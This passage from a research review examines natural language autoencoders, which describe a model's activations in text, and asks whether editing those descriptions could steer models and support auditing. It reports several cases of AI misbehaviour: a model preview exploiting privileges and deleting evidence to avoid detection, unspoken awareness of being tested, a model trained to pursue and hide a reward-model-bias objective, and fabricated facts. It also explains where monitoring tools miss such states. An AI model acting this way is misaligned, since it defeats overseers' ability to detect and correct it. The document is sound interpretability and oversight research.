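Here ε̂ is the AR's estimate of the noise, and λ is the logarithm of aₜ²/bₜ², which runs from −8 (almost all noise) to 8 (almost no noise). Neither extreme is informative, because an almost clean mixture reveals the activation whatever the description contains, and pure noise leaves the AR with only the average, as before. About 96% of the variation used to rank competing descriptions came from λ between −4 and 4. In the four-direction example, "horizontal" raises the expected reward by about log 2, or one bit, which is the information needed to choose between two equally likely pairs.

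Lek and colleagues compared both kinds of training on the same three models. Each cell gives the result for the standard reward, then for Flow-NLA:

| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Text properties correct | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% / 71.9% | 79.7% / 80.3% | 1.63 / 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% / 60.8% | 84.2% / 83.8% | 1.38 / 0.89 |
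| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% / 72.8% | 77.5% / 78.4% | 1.50 / 0.75 |

False claims stayed near or below their level after the warm start, and the descriptions remained roughly as informative about the text. Predictions of whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification improved on Gemma but got worse by 2 points on Qwen and 4 points on Apertus.

This is a useful improvement, but well over half of the claims are still false. It is also unclear why the method works. The four-direction argument explains why the AV isn't rewarded for including some true information, but not why it adds false information. Flow-NLA still rewards anything that helps the AR predict the activation, including a false name. The researchers also began scoring descriptions with a slowly updated average of recent versions of the AR, and they caution that they can't credit the new reward alone because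 the runs differed in other ways.

Lek and colleagues did not test steering, and the usual edit formula cannot be used unchanged because the new AR takes a noisy activation as well as a text. Giving it pure noise would recover the average activation for each text, and the difference between the averages for the original and edited descriptions would give an edit direction. But that would discard the extra information that Flow-NLA learned. UniSteer's procedure might work better. It partly returns an activation to noise while conditioning on one text, then rebuilds it while conditioning on another. The original and edited descriptions could serve as the two texts.

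### Rewarding claims for being true

Bazzani and Mossing add truth to the reward directly. After 500 ordinary training steps, they trained for another 50 with Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge. The judge saw the source text, four sampled continuations of it and a group of descriptions, and gave each description a score s from 1 to 9 for accuracy. The AV's reward increased by

0.0213 × (s − 5) / 4

The number 0.0213 is small, but competing descriptions of the same activation differ little in reconstruction error, so the judge accounted for about half of the variation in reward. Specific, correct claims raised the judge's score the most, and false claims lowered it heavily. The judge also checked predictions against the continuations, so a description could score higher by correctly predicting the next words. Claims about the model's inner state did not affect the judge's score.

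This short phase made checkable claims substantially more accurate, and the only clear loss was in sensitivity to injected concepts. When the researchers added a vector for a concept to the target model's activations, the descriptions mentioned that concept less often than they did before this phase. This is probably because an injected concept has no basis in the text, so mentioning it resembles the kind of claim the judge penalizes.

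That loss matters for editing descriptions because the most interesting claims are about states that the text does not reveal, and the AV may learn to leave these out too. The loss would also weaken the check suggested earlier, in which the AV describes an activation after steering. An AV with this training might not mention the mouse even if the edit had put it there.

Using the judge throughout training made the descriptions vague. For the Korean language event discussed earlier, the ordinary AV invented links to Berkeley and to Loyola Chicago. The AV trained with the judge from the start wrote "Academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is less likely to be false but much less informative. The descriptions became vague even though the judge's instructions gave almost no credit for vague statements, presumably because a wrong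 name lowered the score more than a vague phrase did. With the short phase, a vagueness score rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

The post *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* (July 2026) tests a simpler reward that needs no judge. It starts with an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B and reports that about 90% of the specific claims in its descriptions were unsupported. The added reward was the share of names and numbers in the description that also appear in the source text. Over 800 further training steps, this share rose from 12% to 42%, while FVE stayed at about 0.42. The AV could therefore replace many false names with real ones without hurting reconstruction. But string matching does not check what a sentence claims about a name, and an AV can raise its score by mentioning fewer names.

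Rewarding grounded claims does not appear to help. Dingeto tried selecting the best-grounded descriptions for further training, and also tried reinforcement learning. Both raised the training score, but a separate test of individual claims showed no improvement. The AV had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, train a model to recover the source text from an activation, without reconstructing the activation itself. They then use preference training to favor versions that preserve the gist, the details, and the names and numbers. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, four rounds of this training raised the score for gist from 0.42 to 0.59 and for details from 0.50 to 0.62. The share of highly repetitive outputs also rose, from under 1% to 28%. The method could give auditors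 a more accurate account of the text a model has processed. It is less useful for steering, because it has no AR to turn an edited text back into an activation, and its training rewards agreement with the input rather than information about how the model interprets it.

### What a false detail means for an editor

An editor who notices a false detail will probably want to correct it, but the correction is also an edit and can steer the model. Suppose a description mentions Berkeley where the text has Cornell, and the activation specifies neither. Changing the name gives an edit direction that adds something like "Cornell" and removes something like "Berkeley". Steering with that direction would push the model away from a concept it was not representing, at the strength the editor chose for the intended change.

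Leaving the false detail alone is usually safer. If "Berkeley" appears in both versions, its effect mostly cancels in the subtraction. With direct replacement, nothing is subtracted, so the AR's version of the false detail goes into the target model.

Accidental changes to names are a particular risk. In *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, swapping names, numbers and quotations in descriptions for others of the same kind lowered FVE by 0.219, while changing the topics and styles around them lowered it by 0.072. On Anthropic's released checkpoints, the drops were 0.394 and 0.103. In one description, changing "Bing Maps" to a payment service and Redmond to Austin lowered the score by 0.89, but changing the technical setting to a financial one had almost no effect.

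This seems to conflict with Dingeto's finding that only about 2% of specific claims are grounded, but the tests differ. Dingeto changed one claim at a time, so other mentions could make up for the change, whereas the swap changed every name and quotation at once, probably including quotations of the final token.

The swap test is the more worrying result for editing. An operator might ask a language model to change a description's theme from medicine to finance. If the rewrite also changes a few invented names, those names could account for most of the edit direction. If it keeps them, the AR's output may barely change, and scaling the small difference up to full strength would amplify any noise in it. Comparing the intended edit with one that changes only the names would show how much of the direction comes from them.

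The position of the edit matters too. *some observations about nla explanations* tested the NLA for Gemma-3-12B by deleting paragraphs from its descriptions. Removing the two opening paragraphs, which describe the kind of document and the surrounding text, did little harm to the reconstruction, but removing the last paragraph, which describes the final token and what should follow it, did much more. A theme stated only in the opening paragraph may therefore be the claim that is most likely to be true but changes the AR's output least when edited. Vitenko's edits to VERS descriptions replaced the last paragraph, which may be one reason they had a clear effect.

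The same post found that whitespace and punctuation are harder to reconstruct than whole words, probably because a model can be in many different states at a line break. In both of its steering demonstrations, Anthropic edited descriptions at such tokens, a line break and a closing ">". These can be good places to find a plan or a belief that concerns more than one word, but reconstructions there are less accurate.

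## What descriptions reveal about a model and what they miss

Despite their many false details, descriptions have pointed to things that a model's written output did not show. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised an exploit that gave it extra privileges on a computer, then removed the evidence. Descriptions of its activations characterized the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection, according to Bazzani and Mossing, who cite Anthropic's report on the model. Nobody can check such a claim against the source text, so it needs support from other evidence.

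### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In the blackmail test, descriptions mentioned a constructed scenario even in transcripts whose written reasoning did not. To measure this awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from Claude Opus 4.6's responses in each transcript and described the activation at each one. A grading model then judged whether each description referred to a test, and a transcript counted as showing awareness if at least one did. The grader had to ignore descriptions that only mentioned an exam-like format. It agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

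Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers made three changes that should affect its belief and checked whether the measure moved as expected.

The researchers first compared tests with real use. The measure flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts (4%), both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output. The model voiced awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts only in the blackmail test.

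They also subtracted the model's activations on a prompt that did not announce a test from its activations on a matched prompt that did, and steered the model with the resulting vector. Adding this vector raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure. This happened even on question sets such as MMLU, where the model never mentioned a test.

For the last change, Claude rewrote the user messages of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within noise.

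In the steering test, subtracting the vector is more informative than adding it. The researchers steered at every layer, including the one the AV reads, so the rise after addition may only show that the AV can describe a vector they inserted. The fall after subtraction suggests that the unsteered activations already contained something in that direction.

The measure is useful only for comparisons. One flagged description is enough to count a transcript as aware, so the rate rises with the number of tokens the researchers sample. If each of 50 descriptions had an independent 1% chance of being flagged, about 40% of transcripts would count as aware. A rate of 20% therefore does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The measure can also be too low. In the blackmail test, it was below the rate of spoken awareness because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response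 several thousand tokens long.

### Tracing odd behaviour to its cause

Descriptions also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In the main example, descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", so that word probably didn't cause the switch. The researchers then counted the languages named in descriptions of five transcripts, each of which switched to a different language. The descriptions persistently named the language of the reply, starting well before the reply, and almost never named other foreign languages.

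The model seemed fixed on the user's supposed native language, which made the researchers suspect faulty training data. They later found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language. These examples support their explanation well, though retraining the model without them would be a stronger test.

In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had already worked out 491 while reading the question. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each learned feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active on the original problem and influenced the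 answer more than the feature for the tool's 92.

Descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. That conclusion is less secure because it relies on earlier descriptions not mentioning deception, and descriptions often leave out things that are present.

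Researchers might also have thought of these causes without the descriptions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, gave two older Claude models a summary of each behaviour without its cause and asked for five hypotheses, ten times per model. They also included the rhyming couplet and a case in which Opus 4.6 kept writing a wrong answer that it had apparently memorized. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of the ten attempts. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the summaries, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, the descriptions probably helped more with choosing which plausible guess to test than with finding a cause nobody would have thought of.

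### An audit of a hidden objective

A planted objective makes a cleaner test because the right answer is known. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the modified version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits biases in reward models. Its makers had trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 such biases, then taught it to act on 47 of them and to conceal this. An AI agent investigated the model with various sets of tools, and succeeded if its report established that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon.

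Agents with an NLA could succeed without access to the model's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of the response that labelled this a known reward-model bias. A sparse autoencoder trained at the same layer gave agents features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the general concept of reward-model bias.

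The NLA added nothing for agents that could search only the pretraining documents, which often found the fictional study almost immediately. It also did not significantly increase the number of individual biases that agents found. The researchers extended an earlier grading rubric to credit evidence from the model's internals, which favours tools such as NLAs. But they checked the grader against 22 reports they had graded by hand.

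### Knowledge, hints and made-up facts

Bazzani and Mossing built tests in which the answer is known but the model cannot or does not state it. All the tests use Qwen3-8B.

In the latent-knowledge tests, Qwen3-8B had to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a prose passage was written, or the native language of someone writing in English. The researchers removed documents that gave the answer away, then asked Qwen each question in 32 wordings, once with the document and once with only descriptions of four to eight of its own activations on that document. Qwen was more accurate from the descriptions than from the document with almost every wording. Its activations therefore contained information that it did not use when asked directly. The advantage may not extend to stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone.

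The misleading-hint test checks whether a description reveals the cause of an error. Qwen sees 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marks the correct option, then answers one in which the square marks a wrong option. The hint caused the error if Qwen chooses the marked option but answers correctly without the square, and did not if Qwen chooses the same wrong option either way. A judge has to distinguish the two cases from a description of the activation at the last square.

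For the fabrication test, the researchers wrote 62 impossible office tasks, for example ones that depend on a broken tool. They kept the cases where Qwen reliably made up the missing fact and did not admit it. Some descriptions of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". The judge wrongly flagged only about 1% of descriptions of honest transcripts. But results varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

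After the first 100 training steps, the scores took one of three courses, for which Bazzani and Mossing suggest different explanations:

| After step 100 | Tests | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Misleading hints, age of a blog's author | The activation contains little more information |
| Declining | Period of a passage, method behind a maths answer | The information is there, but other content helps the AR more |
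| Still rising for most of training | Secret words, injected concepts | The AV is still learning to report it |

The explanation for hints is doubtful. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a linear probe found some information about a hint's influence even where no description mentioned a hint. However, that experiment used different models and read a different token.

### Layers and tokens where nothing shows

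In the hidden-objective audit, only the NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint revealed the general concept of reward-model bias. Earlier work with other tools had not found the concept at later layers either, so an AV at the usual depth may have accurately described a layer that no longer contained it. An auditor who had trained only the AV at the usual depth would have missed the objective.

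Descriptions of neighbouring tokens can differ just as much. In the blackmail test, the model sometimes wrote openly that it suspected a test, but descriptions of the tokens right beside that statement did not mention the suspicion. The choice of layer alone doesn't easily explain this, since descriptions of other tokens in the same test did mention suspicion.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* offers some guidance on which descriptions to read. When a user's message contained a malicious instruction, descriptions of tokens inside that instruction were relevant 13 to 66 times as often as descriptions of the surrounding text. In the collection of lies and honest answers, only about 1 to 2% of descriptions were relevant, so an auditor who reads a handful at random will probably find nothing relevant.

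On datasets where few descriptions are relevant, the ranker that uses only a token's position in the chat picked eight tokens per transcript, and 49% of their descriptions were relevant, compared with 19% for random tokens. The best signals computed from the model often ranked the transcript's first token highest because its activation is extreme in every text, but its description was never relevant.

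The most readable token may not be the one that most affects behaviour. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) asked two models to judge ethical dilemmas and added a suggestion that the author was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered the first model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5% and the second's from 76.2% to 72.6%. The first model explicitly mentioned the suggestion in 113 of 500 responses, and the second in only 4 of 500. Much of the suggestion's influence passed through the tokens of the question and through line breaks, indents and punctuation, which few auditors would think to read.

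### Predicting how a model responds to a changed prompt

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether descriptions help explain ordinary behaviour that nobody had planted in the model. Their system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in responses to real user prompts, then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a program that calls randomNum(10, 2). In 26 of 30 responses, it wrote that the function returns values from 2 to 9, when the range is 2 to 11. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30, so the names had caused the mistake.

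Such experiments yield claims with known answers, for example that renaming the parameters would change how often the mistake occurs. A predictor, itself a language model, read the transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In other runs it could also use a tool for reading activations up to five times. With the NLA, each use returned descriptions at up to 32 tokens of its choice. The scores below give the chance that the predictor rated a true claim above a false one:

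| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and Activation Oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript. Allowing more tokens or more uses did not help, and neither did giving the predictor descriptions of every token in short transcripts. Results for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, were similar.

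This is probably because descriptions seldom connect a cause with its effect. They usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the resulting behaviour, but they stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 3 of the 479 claims where it did (0.6%). Looser clues to a causal link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but nearly all of that information was already in the transcript the predictor had.

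Reading descriptions also made the predictor more likely to conclude that an edit would have no effect. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on claims where the edit mattered and rose from 74% to 81% where it did not. In one case, Gemma had to choose a channel on the streaming site Twitch and wrote "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Descriptions at that word mentioned famous streamers, one of whom is called "xqc", so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

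This is strong evidence against relying on descriptions to explain behaviour whose cause is visible in the prompt. It is weaker evidence against using them to find unspoken suspicions, which a transcript may not reveal at all. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that planted objectives are easier to find because narrow training leaves the activations with an unusual concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of ordinary behaviour is harder to pick out because it is one of many things in the prompt.

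### What a model can put into words

Some of what an activation contains may be impossible to describe in text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model with a planted backdoor, a trigger that switches on hidden behaviour, may be unable to name the trigger even though other methods can detect it. They do not know how far this limits NLAs.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, examined which of its internal representations a model can report. The paper, from Anthropic, mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in an activation affects what the model writes, on average over 1,000 prompts:

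J = E[ ∂h_final / ∂h ]

word scores = softmax( W · norm(J h) )

Here *h* is the activation at one layer and token, and *h_final* is the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one. *W* is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final activation into scores for possible next tokens. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Each word in the vocabulary also has its own direction. The researchers use "J-space" to mean the part of an activation that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can reproduce. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations.

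This small part largely determined what the model could report. When the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and name it, it answered "Soccer". After they swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" one, it answered "Rugby". They then split fuller representations of such concepts into the part inside the J-space and the rest, and swapped each part at equal strength. Swapping the part inside the J-space put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest. That 5% disappeared when the researchers kept the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

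The J-space also matters for unspoken steps of reasoning. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model normally continues with 8. Replacing the unspoken concept "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 90 prompts of this kind, swapping the part of the concept inside the J-space produced the expected new answer 61% of the time. Swapping the rest did so 28% of the time, or 6% when the concept could not re-enter the J-space.

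Other abilities do not depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and exchanged the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one:

| Task | Effect of the exchange |
|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Answers "French" |
| Name a famous author in that language | Victor Hugo replaces Gabriel García Márquez |
| Continue the passage | None, the text stays in fluent Spanish |
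| Notice a French sentence inserted in the passage | None, the model still notices it |

Line length is an even clearer example. When the model continued a passage with regular line breaks, it broke lines at about the right width, so it must have kept track of their length. But no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping number directions did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the line length, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

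The lens has directions only for single-token words, and the researchers describe it as incomplete, so some reportable content may lie outside the J-space as they measure it.

An AV could in principle describe more than the model itself can report, because it trains on whole activations. With an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, the descriptions must convey a good deal that lies outside the J-space. More worryingly, they could miss what lies inside it. If the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation, an NLA that leaves 30% unexplained could omit it entirely, though the comparison is rough because the two percentages come from different models and methods. NLAs often do pick up such content, as when they describe planned rhymes or a model's suspicion that it is being tested, but the reward does little to encourage this.

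Im and colleagues found direct evidence that an edit can match a model's activations more closely yet reproduce its behaviour less well. They trained a small network to edit a model's activations so that the model would respond as if the suggestion about the author had been added or removed. When they trained the network to match the model's outputs, it recovered 47.8% of the difference in one model's predictions. When they trained it to match the activations instead, it came closer to the right activations but recovered only 20.4%. In the other model, training to match activations could leave the predictions further off than making no edit. Like this second method, NLA training rewards only a match between activations.

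### When the AV supplies the information

The opposite danger is that the AV adds something the activation does not contain. This is hard to detect because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can tell which part of an activation led the AV to a given claim.

In the hidden-objective audit, some of what the AV described may have come from its own weights rather than from the activation. The AV started as a copy of the modified Haiku model, so it already had some knowledge of the fictional Oxford study. An activation that represented only chocolate in a recipe might have been enough for the AV to supply the rest. This hardly matters for the audit, because the agent learned the true cause either way, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what the model was representing at that moment.

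The same doubt applies to whether the target model knew it was being tested. Some descriptions named the benchmark, such as the coding test SWE-bench, but the AV might have recognized the style of the task when the target model had not. The researchers speculate that this is less likely than if they had simply asked the model whether it was being tested, because the AV receives one activation, not the whole transcript.

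Experiments with secret words show how to rule this explanation out. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* used AVs trained before the models learned their secret words, so the AVs could not have learned them. The prompts did not contain the words either. The descriptions contained a model's own secret word at 12 to 25% of the tokens in these prompts, and another model's word at no more than 2.8%, so the information must have come from the activations. Applying an AV trained on the unmodified Haiku 3.5 to the modified model would be a similar test for the hidden objective.

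### What an operator can edit

An operator can edit only what the description mentions. The subtraction does not change anything missing from both versions of the text, so it stays in the activation, as the metre did in the toy example. If a model suspects that it is being tested but the description at the chosen token does not mention this, deleting text cannot remove the suspicion. The operator could add a sentence saying that the conversation is real, but the AR would then have to produce a useful direction from a sentence the AV did not write, and such additions had no effect in the newsletter's experiment.

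Finding the suspicion at one token may not be enough, because the model may also represent it at other tokens, and attention can carry it from those tokens into later text. Reading more tokens would help, but reading another layer well requires training another NLA.

CHIVE points to another difficulty. A description of the randomNum case might mention both the parameter names and the wrong range, but it probably wouldn't show which one controls the mistake, so the operator wouldn't know which to edit. In the reward-to-penalty edit, the researchers already knew what to change because removing the reward line from the prompt had changed the model's answers.

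If the AV infers something that the activation does not contain, editing that claim adds or removes a concept the model was not using. A model's suspicion that it is being tested would be a good case for finding out how often this happens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed this suspicion with a vector made from two prompts, but did not try deleting it from a description. If deleting it changed the model's behaviour in the blackmail test more than deleting an unrelated sentence did, the activation probably contained the suspicion.

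## Whether text edits could serve as an auditable control for overseers

Suppose an overseer edits a description of a model's activations to remove the model's suspicion that it is being tested, steers with the resulting vector, and sees the model behave differently. Other people should be able to check that result before anyone relies on it. A control is auditable if an independent reviewer can learn from a record what the operator changed and why, repeat the change, and test whether it has the intended effect.

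### What a record would contain

Vitenko's paper on shortening reasoning contains most of the entries that such a record would need. For the test on MATH-500, the record would look like this:

| Entry | Contents | What a reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Remove checks that do not change the answer | Judge whether the aim is acceptable |
| Place | Qwen3-1.7B, layer 20, paragraph breaks in the reasoning from the 256th token on | Compare with the log of the run |
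| Original description (one of 35) | Next probably comes "Or perhaps I made a miscalculation?" | Have the AV describe the saved activation again |
| Edited description | Next probably comes a sentence such as "Therefore, the total is calculated as follows." | Compare the two texts |
| Vector and strength | 2,048 numbers, averaged over 35 edits; as long as the activation | Recompute the vector with the AR |
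| Outputs without and with steering | Average length 5,602 and 3,848 tokens; 91.2% and 88.1% correct | Run both again |
| New description of the steered activation | Not part of VERS | Compare it with the edited description |

The AR always gives the same output for the same text, so a reviewer who recomputes the vector would catch an operator who had steered with a different one. The AV samples its words at random, so the audit record has to include the descriptions, which Vitenko did not save. The record should also give the length of each edit direction before scaling, because that length can't be recovered from the final vector.

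These checks establish where the vector came from, but the reviewer would still have to trust that it does what the edited sentence describes. In the VERS record, that sentence predicts an ordinary next step in a calculation. It gives a reader no reason to expect the lower accuracy and sudden switches into Chinese that Vitenko observed on hard problems.

The reviewer would also have to trust that the original description was true, and that the operator had not tried twenty edits and recorded only the one that worked. Requiring operators to log every attempt would help with the second problem. A dishonest operator could also choose a harmless-looking edit for the vector it produces, and comparing the two texts would not reveal this.

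### The case for and against

The main attraction of edited descriptions is that people can read them, but other steering vectors also come from readable text. Turner and colleagues made one from the words "Love" and "Hate". Vitenko derived a difference-of-means direction from 297 solutions, which a reviewer could also read, though this would take much longer. Both vectors were computed from the target model's own activations, without an AR. An edited description adds text about the model's current state, so the reviewer can see what the operator believed they were changing. This is useful only if the text is accurate, so it could help to edit broad themes, which are accurate more often than names and details.

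Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that making a small edit to a text is simpler than activation patching, which needs a second prompt. A reviewer can read a six-word change in seconds, but the unscaled length of the edit direction is a better measure of the size of the change than the number of words edited.

Non-specialists and AI reviewers can both read the edits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that AI agents can search, cluster and summarize descriptions, so an agent could screen thousands of records for edits that touch on honesty or oversight. This would help reviewers learn what operators intended, but not whether the vectors matched the edited text.

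Fraser-Taliente and colleagues propose a more ambitious system, an activation language model, that would translate between text and activations for many purposes, not just reconstruction. One half would learn to produce steering vectors and probes directly from written descriptions. The other would answer questions about activations and predict how a proposed steering vector would change behaviour, without anyone running the experiment.

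If training scored vectors by their effects, reviewers would have more reason to expect a vector to do what its text describes. HyperSteer already trains a network in roughly this way, but it did worse than prompting on new instructions. Reviewers would also need to check predictions of a vector's effect against real runs, at least until the predictor had a good record.

The simplest objection is that an instruction in the prompt is also readable and doesn't require editing activations. Vitenko's request for concise answers achieved most of the saving that VERS did. The best reply is that instructions cannot reliably change some states. If a model suspects it is being tested, a message denying this may not remove the suspicion, since a test could contain the same message. But researchers auditing Claude Opus 4.6 already used steering vectors to change that suspicion. They made the vectors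 from pairs of prompts, which also leave a readable record. Edited descriptions would therefore have to work better than both instructions and those vectors.

### Editing the written reasoning instead

An overseer can also change a model's written reasoning. This leaves a readable record, and the model processes the changed text directly, so the overseer does not have to trust an AR.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, compared edits to reasoning with edits to activations, though none of their activation edits came from descriptions. Their model, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a small maze drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At 240 points in its reasoning, the researchers added a sentence asserting that its second-choice move was correct, then made it answer immediately. They analysed the 201 cases in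 which this move differed from the one the model eventually made without the sentence:

| Probability of the eventual move before the insertion | Model switched to the inserted move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or higher | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. Another test combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from a different one. The model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made from that prompt.

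The activation edits were much weaker. The researchers edited activations at the last twelve or so reasoning tokens because they could use a small network to estimate from them how decided the model was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing the entire state at those tokens with the state from another decision produced that decision's move in only 20.8% of cases, even at the best layer.

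The comparison is somewhat unfair to activation edits. The inserted sentence stated which move was right, while the activation edits left all the earlier reasoning in place, where the model could still attend to it. Half of the decisions had also settled by about the midpoint of the reasoning, long before the tokens the researchers edited. A method that can read how decided a model is may also not be able to read or change what it has decided. Okcu and colleagues limit their conclusion to the layers and edits they tried.

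Even so, being able to read something from an activation doesn't mean that the activation is a good place to edit. Correcting a model's belief may not change its action either. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but the correctness of its answers to six questions about the maze changed in only 14 cases.

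These results favour editing the model's written reasoning when it states the consideration the overseer wants to change. Editing the activation descriptions would be more useful when the model never writes the consideration down, but the maze experiment did not test this case.

### Requirements for trusting an edit

A reviewer needs a separate check for each way in which a vector's effect could depart from the text:

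| Requirement | Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The AR reads the words in their ordinary sense | Recompute the edit direction with an independent AR | The direction or its effect changes substantially |
| The effect depends on meaning, not phrasing | Steer with several paraphrases of the edit | Their effects differ by more than repeated runs do |
| The effect is specific to the edit | Steer with random vectors and unrelated edits | They have a similar effect |
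| Little else changes | Test other tasks, languages and the quality of the output | Performance falls or odd behaviour appears |
| The new state matches the edited text | Use a second kind of reader | It detects no such change, or a different one |

To guard against private codes, the independent AR must not have been trained on the original AV's descriptions. It must also be accurate enough for disagreement to be informative, as it was in Dingeto's small story models. When Dingeto trained another AR on sentences with different phrasing and order, the results differed by only about 0.05. The check therefore doesn't seem to depend much on how the second AR is trained, at least for simple stories.

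Vitenko tested paraphrases only on the direction of the vector, so they also need testing on the target model's behaviour. The reviewer should set the acceptable differences before seeing any results. Vitenko did this for accuracy, and also dropped the direction meant to increase doubt when it failed a rule set in advance.

One random vector is not enough as a control. On 997 easy GSM8K questions, Vitenko steered with three random vectors of the same norm. One left the average solution length unchanged, while another increased it by 18.9%. The change in the number of marked doubts ranged from an 18% decrease to a 25% increase. An unrelated edit to the same description is a better control because its vector also comes from the AR and so shares features that a random vector lacks. This edit should steer with the same strength as the edit being tested.

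The side effects of steering can be subtle. Vitenko gave another language model 200 pairs of correct MATH-500 solutions, each with one steered and one unsteered solution, without revealing which was which. The model accepted 83.5% of the steered solutions as worked examples for a student and 85.0% of the unsteered ones. On the hardest problems, it accepted 67.5% of the steered solutions and 75.0% of the unsteered ones, but there were only 40 pairs. The test could not detect mistakes caused by steering because it included only correct solutions. All of Vitenko's tests used maths, so the effects on conversation, coding or refusals are unknown.

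A second reader should depend as little as possible on the AV and AR. Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model that takes a direction and writes example texts whose activations point in that direction. A reviewer could give this model the edit direction from the couplet and see whether it writes about mice. They could then run the target model on those texts and measure how closely the activations match the direction. No such direct test exists for an AV's description. In Feng's tests, the examples identified the concepts behind steering vectors about as well as NLA descriptions did. However, the examples don't show how the target model behaves when an operator adds the direction.

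Other existing tools for reading activations would probably miss small errors. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* also tested an Activation Oracle and the logit lens, which applies a model's final prediction step to an earlier activation to list likely words. When a language model used their output to rank true accounts of conversations above altered ones, its gain was 19% with the oracle and at most 7% with the logit lens. The gains with NLA descriptions were similarly low. The paper proves that neither a description nor an activation can contain more information about the conversation than the transcript does, so a reviewer should check facts about the conversation in the transcript.

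### Training the model to be readable

Even a good reader can't report information that is missing from the activation. Dingeto therefore tried changing the target model instead of the NLA. The method, RECAP, adds small linear predictors during training. They read an activation and try to predict chosen facts about the text, such as whether particular words occurred recently. Training reduces the combined loss

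L = L_text + w · L_facts

where L_text is the usual error in predicting the next token, L_facts is the predictors' error, and w sets how much the second counts. Both the predictors and the target model learn from L_facts, so the model learns to keep the chosen facts readable.

A predictor and a model that train together could develop a private code, just as an AV and AR can, so Dingeto judged the results only with new probes fitted after training. With 512 chosen words, most of which are absent from any given passage, the predictors reached a low error by always predicting "absent". The new probes exposed this failure because they could not read any of the words. Giving present and absent words equal weight in the loss fixed the problem.

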